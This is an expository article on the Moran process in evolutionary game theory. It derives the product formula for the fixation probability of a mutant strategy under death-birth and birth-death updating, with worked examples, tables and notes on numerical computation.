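# The Moran death-birth process and the exact fixation probability of a mutant strategy

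## The Moran process, and what it means for a strategy to take over

The Moran process is a model of evolution in a population of constant size N. At each step one individual dies and one reproduces, so the mix of types can change but the population size can't. Population geneticists use the model to study the spread of a mutant gene. Evolutionary game theorists, who study behaviour whose success depends on what others do, use it to study the spread of a strategy. A central quantity in both fields is the fixation probability ρ, the chance that a single mutant's type takes over the whole population. If the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current number of mutants, a product formula gives ρ exactly.

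The statistician Patrick Moran introduced the model in *Random processes in genetics* (1958). In Sewall Wright's earlier model, each new generation replaced the old one all at once. Moran had births and deaths happen one at a time, so that generations overlap. This made the mathematics easier. Ewens notes in *Mathematical Population Genetics* (2006) that Moran's model allows explicit expressions for many quantities, though strictly it applies only to organisms with one copy of each gene.

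Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, and Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, brought games into the Moran process by analysing a version with frequency-dependent fitness, in which an individual's reproductive success depends on how many others play each strategy. Others had simulated an equivalent process in the late 1990s. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, placed the players on networks and studied a rule they named death-birth updating. This rule is still in standard use, for example in *Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026).

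### Payoff and fitness

Each individual plays one of two strategies, C or D, and a_XY is the payoff to a player of X who meets a player of Y. These four payoffs define the game. The donation game, a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, needs only two parameters, b and c. A cooperator (C) gives up a payoff of c so that its partner gains b, where b is greater than c, and a defector (D) does nothing.

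| Payoff to the row player | meets C | meets D |
|---|---|---|
| C | a_CC = b − c | a_CD = −c |
| D | a_DC = b | a_DD = 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting pays c more than cooperating. Yet two cooperators each earn b − c, and two defectors earn nothing.

Payoff affects reproduction through fitness:

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff

The number w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity. At w = 0 the game has no effect and everyone has fitness 1. Weak selection means w close to 0, and Ohtsuki and colleagues justify it by arguing that any one game is only one of many factors in an individual's success. "Payoff" may be an average over partners, as in the formulas of Nowak and colleagues, or a sum, as in those of Ohtsuki and colleagues. If everyone has the same number of partners, the choice only rescales w.

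Fitness must be positive because an individual's chance of reproducing is its own fitness divided by the total fitness of all the candidates. A negative fitness would make that chance negative, and a fitness of zero would bar the individual from ever reproducing. In the donation game, a lone cooperator among defectors has an average payoff of −c and therefore a fitness of 1 − w − wc, which is positive only if the selection intensity w is below 1/(1 + c). With c = 1, w must be below one half. The extreme case w = 1, where fitness equals payoff, is impossible unless one adds a constant to every payoff.

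### One step in a population of five

A well-mixed population, where everyone meets and competes with everyone else equally, has two cooperators and three defectors. Let b = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.2, and let each individual's payoff be its average over interactions with the four others.

A cooperator meets one cooperator and three defectors. Its payoffs are 3, −1, −1 and −1, which average 0, so its fitness is 0.8. A defector meets two cooperators and two defectors. Its payoffs are 4, 4, 0 and 0, which average 2, so its fitness is 1.2.

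Under death-birth updating, one individual dies first, each with probability 1/5. The other four then compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. A defector dies with probability 3/5, leaving two cooperators and two defectors with a total fitness of 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 4. Each cooperator then fills the place with probability 0.8/4 = 0.2 and each defector with probability 1.2/4 = 0.3. One of the two cooperators therefore fills it with probability 0.4, so the number of cooperators rises from two to three with probability 3/5 × 0.4 = 0.24.

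Suppose instead that a cooperator dies, which happens with probability 2/5. The remaining cooperator and three defectors compete for the empty place, with a total fitness of 4.4. The cooperator takes it with probability 0.8/4.4, or about 0.18, and each defector with probability about 0.27. The probability that any of the three defectors takes it is about 0.82, so the number of cooperators falls to one with probability 2/5 × 0.82, or about 0.33. In the remaining cases, the newcomer has the same strategy as the individual that died, so the number of cooperators doesn't change.

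Birth-death updating reverses the order. One of the five individuals first reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces one of the other four at random. Total fitness is now 5.2, so each cooperator reproduces with probability 0.8/5.2, about 0.15, and each defector with probability 0.23. The number of cooperators rises if either cooperator reproduces (0.31) and the offspring replaces a defector (3/4), which gives a probability of 0.23. It falls if any defector reproduces (0.69) and the offspring replaces a cooperator (2/4), which gives 0.35.

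The two rules can also describe learning, since Ohtsuki and colleagues note that reproduction may be "genetic or cultural". In the cultural reading of death-birth updating, a death is a random person reconsidering and dropping their old strategy. That person then copies a neighbour, with a preference for neighbours who do well. The person's own success plays no part, which is a strong assumption about how people learn. Ohtsuki and colleagues also study imitation updating, which relaxes this assumption by letting the person keep the old strategy, weighted by their own fitness. In the population of five, a defector who reconsiders would then become a cooperator with probability 1.6/5.2, about 0.31, compared with 0.4 under death-birth updating.

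| Rule | Cooperators gain one | Cooperators lose one | Loss relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 0.240 | 0.327 | 1.36 |
| Birth-death | 0.231 | 0.346 | 1.50 |
| Imitation | 0.185 | 0.277 | 1.50 |

The last column matters most for fixation, since steps that change nothing only delay it. Defectors have the advantage under all three rules, but a little less under death-birth updating, because a defector's death also removes a strong competitor for the empty place. In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) describe this effect as noise, since an individual of high fitness may die before it can reproduce, which brings the outcome closer to pure luck. In a large well-mixed population, one competitor more or less hardly matters, so the difference between the rules becomes negligible. On a network, where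 only the dead individual's neighbours compete, the order of events can determine whether selection helps cooperators at all.

In Moran's own model, it makes no difference whether birth or death comes first. Ewens describes the birth first and adds that the parent may be the one to die. Itoh, in *Interacting Particle Systems for Random Genetic Drift*, describes the death first but still counts the dying individual's type when drawing the replacement. The two draws are independent in both descriptions, so if i of the N individuals are of one type, that type gains a member with probability (i/N) × (N − i)/N either way. The order starts to matter when the dying individual is excluded from the draw for a parent and fitness differs.

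### A clash of names

A birth-death chain is different from birth-death updating. In probability theory, a birth-death chain (or birth-death process) is any random process on the numbers 0 to N that moves by at most one per step. The number of cooperators in the example is such a chain under all three rules, including death-birth updating. The literature does little to distinguish the two terms. Taylor and colleagues write that their model "defines a birth–death process", meaning the chain, though the model also uses birth-death updating. Zukewich and colleagues call evolution on networks a birth-death process and then list both update rules under that name.

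Many recent authors write Bd for birth-death and dB for death-birth, as in *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (2025), which studies populations that switch at random between the two. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (McAvoy and Allen, 2019) explains that the capital letter marks the event on which selection acts. In both rules, selection acts on birth, and death does not depend on fitness.

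### Why one strategy must take over

The model has no mutation, so newcomers always copy the strategy of someone already present. A strategy that has died out therefore cannot return, and a population of all cooperators or all defectors never changes. The mutant's strategy either reaches fixation, meaning that everyone has it, or disappears.

A population cannot stay mixed forever. In the population of five, two cooperators can vanish in two steps. The first loss has probability 0.327, and the second has probability 0.2, because once the last cooperator dies, only defectors are left to fill the place. Extinction within two steps therefore has a probability of at least 0.065. From every mixed state, some sequence of at most N − 1 steps leaves only one strategy. Take one such sequence for each state, and let ε be the smallest of their probabilities, which is positive because every fitness is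 positive. The chance that the population is still mixed after m blocks of N − 1 steps is then at most (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows. The same argument holds for any network in which a chain of links joins every pair of individuals.

In the Moran process, the population is finite and random fluctuations sometimes carry the less fit type to fixation, as *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) stresses. In the older theory of infinite populations, a strategy that always has the higher payoff displaces the other with certainty. For a finite population, we therefore need the probability of fixation and a standard to compare it with.

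The standard for comparison is the fixation probability of a neutral mutant, which has the same fitness as everyone else. It can be found by giving each of the N individuals a different surname, which offspring inherit, and keeping everyone's fitness equal. Surnames can disappear but no new ones arise, so by the argument above, applied to each surname against all the rest, only one is left in the end. In a well-mixed population, all individuals are in the same position, so each surname has the same chance of being the last. These N chances add up to 1, so a neutral mutant has fixation probability 1/N. A neutral type that starts with i members has i of the surnames, so its fixation probability is i/N.

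The same symmetry holds on a cycle, a ring on which everyone has exactly two neighbours, but it fails on networks where some individuals have more neighbours than others. McAvoy and Allen show that under death-birth updating, when all links are equally strong, an individual's chance of founding the whole future population is proportional to its number of links. On a star with one centre and four outer members, a neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/2 if it starts at the centre and 1/8 if it starts at an outer position. The average over the five positions is still 1/5, so 1/N remains the right benchmark for a mutant that appears at a random position.

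### Two meanings of "favoured"

The fixation probability is ρ_C for one cooperator among defectors and ρ_D for one defector among cooperators. Selection favours the fixation of C if ρ_C is above 1/N, the fixation probability of a neutral mutant. Selection favours C over D if ρ_C is above ρ_D. In that case, if mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population spends more time all C than all D in the long run. Zukewich and colleagues call a strategy "beneficial" in the first case and "favoured" in the second, but other authors use "favoured" for either.

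Neither property implies the other in general. Taylor and colleagues give examples for strategies A and B under birth-death updating, with fitness equal to total payoff. In one example, a_AA = 2.9, a_AB = 1.8, a_BA = 2.2 and a_BB = 2. In a population of four, their formula gives fixation probabilities of 0.235 for A and 0.230 for B. Selection favours A over B, but it opposes the fixation of either because both probabilities are below the neutral 0.25. In another example, the payoffs are 1.9, 1.1, 2 and 1 in the same order, and both strategies have fixation probabilities above 1/N at every population size from 30 to 649. At N = 50, A's fixation probability is about three quarters of B's, so selection favours the fixation of A but also favours B over A.

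Differences this small are hard to establish by simulation, which has sampling error that an exact formula avoids. Ohtsuki and colleagues estimated ρ_C on networks by running a million simulations, each starting with a single cooperator at a random position, and counting those that ended in fixation. With N = 100, a neutral mutant would reach fixation in about 10,000 of a million runs, with a standard deviation of about 100, so a one per cent advantage over the neutral benchmark would be no larger than the sampling error.

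Both comparisons are also separate from whether a new mutant is fitter than its neighbours when it first appears. In the first example, a lone A is less fit than the resident Bs at every population size above three, but in populations of 10 to 76 it reaches fixation more often than a neutral mutant would. A is at a disadvantage only while it is rare, and in populations of this size it gets past that stage by chance often enough that its later advantage more than compensates.

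## From one-step probabilities to the fixation probability

In a well-mixed population with two strategies, the number of mutants, i, fully describes the current state. Let λ_i be the probability that i mutants become i + 1 in one step, and μ_i the probability that they become i − 1. The number stays the same with probability 1 − λ_i − μ_i. The states 0 and N are absorbing, meaning the chain never leaves them. In the population of five under death-birth updating, λ_2 = 0.240 and μ_2 = 0.327.

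These one-step probabilities define a birth-death chain, and the fixation probability follows from them by elementary algebra. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) points out that the same algebra applies whichever update rule produced them. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* treats the number of mutants as the position of a random walker, so fixation means reaching N before 0.

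### The derivation

Let x_i be the probability that the mutants take over when there are now i of them. Two values need no calculation: x_0 = 0 and x_N = 1. For any i in between, consider the next step. The number rises with probability λ_i, and the chance of a takeover is then x_(i+1). It falls with probability μ_i, and the chance is then x_(i−1). Otherwise the chance is still x_i. Weighting the three cases by their probabilities gives

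x_i = λ_i x_(i+1) + (1 − λ_i − μ_i) x_i + μ_i x_(i−1)

Subtract x_i from both sides and collect the terms:

λ_i (x_(i+1) − x_i) = μ_i (x_i − x_(i−1))

Each bracket is the difference between two neighbouring values. Write y_i = x_i − x_(i−1), which is the amount that the i-th mutant adds to the chance of a takeover. Dividing by λ_i, and writing q_i for μ_i/λ_i, gives

y_(i+1) = q_i y_i

So each difference is the previous one multiplied by a known ratio. The first difference is y_1 = x_1 − x_0 = x_1, which is the fixation probability ρ of a single mutant. The second is q_1 ρ, the third is q_1 q_2 ρ, and the last, y_N, is ρ times the product of all the ratios from q_1 to q_(N−1).

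Now add up all N differences. In the sum (x_1 − x_0) + (x_2 − x_1) + … + (x_N − x_(N−1)), everything cancels except x_N − x_0, which is 1. Therefore

ρ (1 + q_1 + q_1 q_2 + … + q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_(N−1)) = 1

or, in compact notation,

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_(j=1..N−1) Π_(i=1..j) q_i)

where Σ stands for a sum and Π for a product. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, derive the formula by the same steps.

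If the population starts with i mutants, we add up only the first i differences:

x_i = (1 + Σ_(j=1..i−1) Π_(k=1..j) q_k) / (1 + Σ_(j=1..N−1) Π_(k=1..j) q_k)

The same chain also describes the opposite mutant. Suppose that i counts cooperators. A lone defector among cooperators is then the state i = N − 1, and the defector's strategy takes over exactly when the cooperators fail to. Its fixation probability is ρ_D = 1 − x_(N−1), which is the last difference, y_N. Since ρ_C is the first difference, y_1, the derivation has already given us the relation between them:

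ρ_D = ρ_C × q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_(N−1)

ρ_C / ρ_D = Π_(i=1..N−1) λ_i/μ_i

Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies*, handle the opposite mutant another way. They relabel births as deaths and count from the other end, so the ratio at i becomes the inverse of the ratio at N − i. The product formula then applies unchanged to the relabelled chain.

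### What the products mean

The product q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_j is the increase in the fixation probability from going from j to j + 1 mutants, divided by the increase from having the first mutant. For the population of five, repeating the earlier death-birth calculation for one, three and four cooperators gives all the ratios, and the rest of the table follows from them.

| Cooperators i | q_i | Gain from the i-th, relative to the first | Chance of takeover x_i | Neutral chance i/N |
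|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.364 | 1.500 | 0.240 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.283 | 2.045 | 0.437 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.231 | 2.625 | 0.689 | 0.8 |
| 5 | – | 3.231 | 1 | 1 |

The gains add up to 10.401, so ρ_C = 1/10.401, or 0.096. A lone defector takes over with probability 3.231/10.401, or 0.311. Selection is against the cooperators at every stage, so every ratio is above 1 and each additional cooperator raises the fixation probability by more than the one before.

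If all the ratios are 1, all the gains are equal and ρ = 1/N. This second proof of the neutral benchmark is more general than the surname argument. As Traulsen and Hauert note, the result holds for any random walk in which steps up and down are equally likely at each intermediate state, regardless of how often the walk moves.

The two meanings of "favoured" correspond to different conditions on the N − 1 products q_1, q_1 q_2 and so on in the formula. The fixation probability ρ_C is above 1/N exactly when these products average less than 1, and above ρ_D exactly when the last product, which contains every ratio, is less than 1. In the example from Taylor and colleagues with four individuals, where selection favoured A over B but opposed the fixation of both, the products are 1.148, 1.130 and 0.982. Their average, 1.087, is above 1, while the last product is below 1.

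Reversing the order of events explains the ratio formula directly. Any history in which a lone cooperator's strategy reaches fixation goes from 1 to N − 1 cooperators by some route before its final step. Following that route backwards and then removing the last cooperator gives a history in which a lone defector's strategy reaches fixation. Any detour in the first history occurs in reverse in the second with the same probability, and the steps that leave the number of cooperators unchanged also match. The two probabilities therefore differ only in that the first includes a factor λ_1 λ_2 ⋯ λ_(N−1) for one climb through every level, while the second includes μ_1 μ_2 ⋯ μ_(N−1) for one descent. Every pair of histories has this same ratio of probabilities, so the totals ρ_C and ρ_D have it as well.

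Steps in which nothing changes dropped out of the derivation when we subtracted x_i from both sides. After that, λ_i and μ_i mattered only through their ratio. With two cooperators in the population of five, 43 per cent of steps change nothing, but the number of cooperators eventually changes, and when it does, it rises with probability 0.240/(0.240 + 0.327) = 0.423. We could therefore record the chain only when its state changes. Karlin and Taylor (1975), in *A First Course in Stochastic Processes*, call this record the embedded random walk and use it in the same way. It visits the same states in the same order as the full chain, so it ends in the same state. It doesn't show how long fixation takes, because that depends on the steps it leaves out.

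### A chain with three individuals

Take N = 3, with q_1 = 2 and q_2 = 1/2. A lone mutant is twice as likely to disappear as to gain a companion, and two mutants are twice as likely to take over as to fall back to one. The two products are q_1 = 2 and q_1 q_2 = 1, so

ρ = 1/(1 + 2 + 1) = 1/4

The opposite mutant's fixation probability is 1/4 × q_1 q_2, which is also 1/4. We can check x_1 without the formula by using the embedded walk. From one mutant, the walk moves up with probability 1/3, so x_1 = x_2/3. From two, it moves up with probability 2/3, so x_2 = 2/3 + x_1/3. Solving these equations gives x_1 = 1/4 and x_2 = 3/4.

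Neither strategy has an advantage over the other, but a mutant of either type is less likely to fix than a neutral mutant, whose fixation probability is 1/3. This is because each strategy is at a disadvantage when rare, and a new mutant always starts out rare.

Exchanging the two ratios gives q_1 = 1/2 and q_2 = 2. Their product is still 1 and the two fixation probabilities are still equal, but both are now 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1) = 0.4, which is above the neutral value. The order of the ratios does not affect ρ_C/ρ_D, but it does affect ρ_C and ρ_D, because q_1 is a factor in every product and q_(N−1) in only one. What happens to the first few mutants therefore has the most influence on the fixation probability.

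### Computing the answer

Multiplying out each product separately takes (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 multiplications, or nearly half a million when N = 1,000. Taking out common factors makes most of this work unnecessary:

1/ρ = 1 + q_1 (1 + q_2 (1 + q_3 (1 + … (1 + q_(N−1)) … )))

To compute ρ, we start with s = 1 and replace s with 1 + q_i s for i = N − 1, N − 2, ..., 1. Then ρ = 1/s. This takes N − 1 multiplications and N − 1 additions. In the population of five, s goes from 1 to 2.231, 3.863, 6.267 and 10.401. After the step that uses q_i, 1/s is the probability that a population with i mutants reaches N mutants before falling to i − 1.

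Working upwards from q_1 is a better way to get x_i for every starting number. The calculation keeps a running product and a running sum, stores the sum at each stage, and divides all the stored sums by the last one.

Ferreira and Neves quote Ewens's description of the formula as "unwieldy", and explain that sums of products are hard to interpret except in simple cases. Calculating the formula numerically is easier, because all the terms are positive, so nothing cancels and rounding errors stay small. One exception occurs when ρ_D is very small. If it is 10^−20, a computer working with the usual sixteen digits rounds x_(N−1) to exactly 1, and 1 − x_(N−1) comes out as zero. Calculating ρ_D as ρ_C times the product of the ratios avoids this.

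The other danger is overflow. Standard floating-point numbers end near 1.8 × 10^308. If every q_i is 2, the sum is 2^N − 1, which passes that limit once N reaches 1,024. The remedy is to store L = log s in place of s. Start with L = 0 and, for each i from N − 1 down to 1, compute

t = log q_i + L, and then the new L = log(1 + e^t)

When t is positive, the new L is computed as t + log(1 + e^(−t)), which gives the same number without a large exponential. At the end, log ρ_C = −L, and log ρ_D is log ρ_C plus the sum of the logarithms of all the ratios. With N = 2,000 and every ratio equal to 2, ρ_C is about 10^−602, which is far too small to store as an ordinary floating-point number, but its logarithm can be stored easily.

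### When the formula applies

The derivation used three properties of the chain, one of which is that the number of mutants changes by at most one per step. In Wright's model, where a whole generation is replaced at once, the number can jump from any mixed state to any other. The first-step equation for x_i therefore contains every other x_j, and the difference between one pair of neighbouring values no longer determines the next. A computer can still solve the N − 1 equations together, but there is no product formula. Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2016), in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*, study the case in which one strategy is always fitter by at least some fixed factor. They prove that its fixation probability from i individuals lies between two expressions of the form (1 − r^i)/(1 − r^N), with a different constant r in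 each. That expression would be exact for a birth-death chain in which every q_i equals r.

The derivation also divided by λ_i, so λ_i must be positive for every i from 1 to N − 1. If some λ_i is zero, the number of mutants can never exceed i, and ρ is zero. This happens at i = 1 when a lone cooperator has zero fitness. The formula still works if some μ_i is zero. Every product that includes it is then zero, so the formula correctly gives the opposite mutant a fixation probability of zero.

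The third condition, and the easiest to overlook, is that the number of mutants alone must determine the probabilities of the next step. This holds in a well-mixed population, where individuals with the same strategy are interchangeable. It fails under death-birth updating for three individuals of equal fitness in a line. The middle one has two neighbours and each end has only one, so the probabilities also depend on where the mutants are.

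Suppose the only mutant is in the middle. With probability 2/3, an individual at one end dies and its only neighbour, the mutant, fills the place. With probability 1/3, the mutant dies and a resident replaces it. So λ = 2/3, μ = 1/3 and μ/λ = 1/2.

Suppose instead that the mutant is at one end. The number of mutants rises only if the middle individual dies and the mutant's offspring replaces it, which has probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The number falls if the mutant dies, which has probability 1/3, so the ratio of the probability of a fall to that of a rise is 2. Both populations have one mutant out of three, but there is no single q_1 to put into the formula. The fixation probabilities are 1/2 from the middle and 1/4 from an end, as the rule about numbers of links predicts.

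The first-step method still works here, but it needs one unknown for each arrangement of mutants instead of one for each number of mutants, and a network of N individuals has up to 2^N arrangements. *Environmental Evolutionary Graph Theory* (2013) reduces the number of unknowns by assigning a single pair of one-step probabilities to each number of mutants. It then applies the product formula, but presents the result as a mean-field approximation, which ignores who is next to whom.

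Adding a third strategy causes a similar problem even in a well-mixed population, because describing the state then takes two numbers. Ferreira and Neves represent the states as points on a triangular grid, where one step can lead to any of six neighbours. With 100 individuals, the grid has 5,151 points. They prove that the first-step equations still have exactly one solution, but finding it means solving a large linear system. They also derive upper and lower bounds by comparing the process with birth-death chains for two strategies.

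### Where the formula comes from

Christine Taylor and colleagues write down the first-step equations for their game and cite the textbook by Karlin and Howard Taylor for the solution. The book contains the formula, though its main theorem on the subject is about a different chain.

That theorem concerns a population with no upper limit, in continuous time, where only the state 0 is absorbing. Write W_i for the product q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_i. If the infinite sum 1 + W_1 + W_2 + … is finite, a population that starts with m individuals dies out with probability

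(W_m + W_(m+1) + …) / (1 + W_1 + W_2 + …)

If the sum is infinite, extinction is certain. The proof uses the same differences as above. λ_i and μ_i are now rates, but only their ratio matters, so continuous time doesn't change the answer. The infinite chain has no last state to fix the scale, as x_N = 1 does in the finite chain, so Karlin and Taylor need a separate argument that the probability of extinction shrinks to zero as the starting number grows. In the finite formula, the probability of extinction from m mutants is the theorem's fraction with both sums cut off at W_(N−1), and it approaches the theorem's expression as N grows.

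The exact finite result appears in an earlier chapter as an exercise, which is to find the absorption probabilities for a chain on 0 to N that moves by at most one at each step and has both ends absorbing. The book gives the answer, which agrees with the product formula, but no proof. A footnote elsewhere describes the adjustments for a finite number of states as "even simpler and left to the reader". A more elementary book by the same two authors, *An Introduction to Stochastic Modeling* (Taylor and Karlin, 1998), has a fuller treatment. It applies the method of differences to a simple case and then states the general finite formula, with idle steps allowed.

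That simple case is the seventeenth-century gambler's ruin problem. Two players have N coins between them and bet one coin at a time until one player has them all. If the first player wins each bet with probability p, the number of coins that player holds is a birth-death chain in which every ratio is (1 − p)/p. Karlin and Taylor solve this case by guessing that the answer is built from powers of a fixed number, which works only because the odds never change. The method of differences also works when the odds change, so it can handle games in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is.

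Population geneticists also had the formula well before 1975. Ferreira and Neves write that it has been known "at least since" Moran. Karlin and Taylor include an exercise about a population in which one individual at a time dies and is replaced. Selection acts on death, so members of one type are more likely to die by a constant factor, while the newcomer's type depends only on how common each type is. With i individuals of the first type, λ_i and μ_i both contain the factor i(N − i), which cancels in the ratio. Every q_i is then the same number, and finding the fixation probability becomes a gambler's ruin problem.

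## A mutant with constant fitness in a well-mixed population

Suppose that a mutant and all its descendants have fitness r, while the other individuals, called residents, have fitness 1. These values stay the same however common the mutants become. A mutant with r = 1.1 has a 10 per cent advantage, and one with r below 1 has a disadvantage. Taylor and colleagues treat this as a special kind of game in which a mutant receives r from every partner and a resident receives 1, so an individual's payoff doesn't depend on its partner's type.

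### Birth-death updating

With i mutants, the total fitness of the population is ir + N − i. The number of mutants rises if a mutant reproduces and its offspring replaces one of the N − i residents. It falls if a resident reproduces and its offspring replaces a mutant. The offspring can land on any of the N − 1 individuals other than its parent, so

λ_i = ir/(ir + N − i) × (N − i)/(N − 1)

μ_i = (N − i)/(ir + N − i) × i/(N − 1)

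Almost everything cancels in the ratio, which leaves q_i = 1/r for every i. The number of mutants therefore behaves like the coins of a gambler who wins each bet with probability r/(r + 1). The product of the first j ratios is r^(−j), and the product formula becomes

1/ρ = 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − 1/r cancels all but the first and last terms on the right, so

ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^(−N))

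At r = 1 this fraction is 0/0, but the series still gives the neutral value 1/N. In *The mean time for absorption in a process of genetic type*, Ewens credits Moran with the result, stated as the probability that a type dies out from any starting number.

A single resident-type individual among mutants of fitness r has relative fitness 1/r. Only relative fitness matters, so replacing r with 1/r gives its fixation probability, (1 − r)/(1 − r^N). The fixation probability of a single mutant among residents is r^(N−1) times this, which agrees with the ratio formula.

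### Death-birth updating

A resident dies with probability (N − i)/N, leaving i mutants and N − i − 1 residents to compete for the place. A mutant dies with probability i/N, leaving i − 1 mutants and N − i residents. Hence

λ_i = (N − i)/N × ir/(ir + N − i − 1)

μ_i = i/N × (N − i)/((i − 1)r + N − i)

and the ratio, which Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics*, also use, is

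q_i = (1/r) × (ir + N − i − 1)/((i − 1)r + N − i)

The large fraction is the total fitness of the competitors after a resident dies, divided by their total fitness after a mutant dies. If r is above 1, a mutant's death removes a strong competitor, as a defector's death did in the population of five, so q_i is slightly larger than 1/r. With N = 10 and r = 1.1, every q_i is between 0.918 and 0.920, and 1/r is 0.909.

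These ratios change with i, but their products are still simple. Let T_i = ir + N − 1 − i, the total fitness of N − 1 survivors of whom i are mutants. The numerator of the large fraction is T_i and its denominator is T_(i−1). When we multiply q_1, q_2 and so on up to q_j, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and only T_j and T_0 = N − 1 remain:

q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_j = r^(−j) × (N − 1 − j + jr)/(N − 1)

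The right-hand side equals 1 when j = 0, so 1/ρ is the sum of these expressions from j = 0 to N − 1. To add them up, split each into a part (N − 1 − j) r^(−j) and a part j r^(−(j−1)), both divided by N − 1. Now collect the terms that contain a given power r^(−k). The expression for j = k contributes N − 1 − k of them and the expression for j = k + 1 contributes k + 1, which makes N for every k from 0 to N − 2. Therefore

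1/ρ = N/(N − 1) × (1 + 1/r + … + 1/r^(N−2))

The series is the one from birth-death updating with its last term missing, so

ρ = (1 − 1/N) × (1 − 1/r)/(1 − r^(−(N−1)))

### Why the formula contains N − 1

Apart from the factor 1 − 1/N, this is Moran's formula for a population with one member fewer. The reason becomes clear if we count the population just after each death, when only N − 1 individuals are alive. Between one count and the next, one of the N − 1 reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and then one of the N individuals now alive dies at random. With k mutants among the N − 1, the next count is higher with probability

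kr/(kr + N − 1 − k) × (N − 1 − k)/N

and lower with probability

(N − 1 − k)/(kr + N − 1 − k) × k/N

Just after each death, the population has N − 1 members. From one such count to the next, the probability of losing a mutant divided by the probability of gaining one is 1/r. Death-birth updating counted this way is therefore a birth-death process in a population of N − 1, and Moran's formula applies to it. The initial mutant survives to the first count with probability 1 − 1/N, so the fixation probability is Moran's formula for N − 1 individuals multiplied by 1 − 1/N.

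In a population of two, the formula gives ρ = 1/2 for every r. One of the two individuals dies at random and the other's offspring always replaces it, so fitness has no effect. Under birth-death updating, the mutant reaches fixation with probability r/(r + 1), which is about 0.91 for r = 10.

### The cap on very fit mutants

As r grows without limit, the fixation probability approaches 1 under birth-death updating but only 1 − 1/N under death-birth updating. Under death-birth updating, the initial mutant has a 1/N chance of being the first to die, before it can reproduce. If it survives the first death, its offspring fills the vacancy, because in this limit mutants always outcompete residents. Every later death then leaves at least one mutant alive to fill the vacancy, so the mutants reach fixation.

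Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2020) give a version of this argument for networks in *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating*. If every individual has d neighbours, the mutant dies before any of its neighbours with probability 1/(d + 1), and its type then goes extinct. In a well-mixed population everyone else is a neighbour, so d = N − 1 and the bound is again 1 − 1/N.

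Birth-death updating has no such cap because a very fit mutant is almost always the next to reproduce, so it usually produces a second mutant before any resident's offspring can replace it. Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, study the risk of early loss using the probability that the first change in the number of mutants is a decrease. In a well-mixed population under birth-death updating, this probability is 1/(r + 1). Under death-birth updating, q_1 gives (r + N − 2)/(rN + N − 2). For ten individuals and r = 10, these probabilities are 0.09 and 0.17, and the corresponding fixation probabilities are 0.90 and 0.81.

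### Comparing the two rules

For the more modest advantage r = 1.1, the fixation probabilities are as follows.

| N | Birth-death | Death-birth | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.148 | 0.142 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.010 |

In a population of ten, the advantage raises the mutant's fixation probability above the neutral value by 48 per cent under birth-death updating and by 42 per cent under death-birth updating. A disadvantage also has a smaller effect under death-birth updating. With r = 0.9 and N = 10, the mutant takes over with probability 0.063, compared with 0.059 under birth-death updating. Hindersin and Traulsen therefore describe death-birth updating as a suppressor of selection relative to birth-death updating.

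When r is close to 1, expanding the two formulas gives approximately

birth-death: ρ ≈ (1/N) × (1 + (N − 1)(r − 1)/2)

death-birth: ρ ≈ (1/N) × (1 + (N − 2)(r − 1)/2)

A slight advantage therefore has (N − 2)/(N − 1) times as much effect on the fixation probability under death-birth updating as under birth-death updating. This ratio is 0 when N = 2, 1/2 when N = 3 and about 0.99 when N = 100.

The gap is small, but it matters when judging whether a network strengthens or weakens selection, because the well-mixed population is the standard of comparison. Suppose a mutant with r = 1.1 on a network of ten individuals takes over with probability 0.145 under death-birth updating. The network strengthens selection, because the well-mixed probability under the same rule is 0.142. Comparing 0.145 with the birth-death value of 0.148 would wrongly suggest that the network weakens selection. Hindersin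 and Traulsen insist on a separate benchmark for each rule because they study small networks.

If each step follows one rule or the other at random, the number of mutants still follows a birth-death chain and the product formula still holds, but Tkadlec and colleagues report that it no longer simplifies. They computed it numerically for a range of population sizes and values of r. The average of the two closed formulas, weighted by how often each rule applies, was well within 1 per cent of the exact answer, and mostly within 0.1 per cent.

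### Order or exclusion?

The two rules differ in which event comes first, but they also differ in who takes part in the second event. Suppose that, under death-birth updating, the dead individual could compete for its own place. The competitors would then have total fitness ir + N − i whoever had died, and the one-step probabilities would be

λ_i = (N − i)/N × ir/(ir + N − i)

μ_i = i/N × (N − i)/(ir + N − i)

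If a parent's offspring can replace the parent itself under birth-death updating, the N − 1 in λ_i and μ_i becomes N, which gives the same pair of expressions with the factors in the opposite order. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015), in *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*, conclude that the two rules are then completely equivalent. Both produce the same chain, with q_i = 1/r and Moran's fixation probability.

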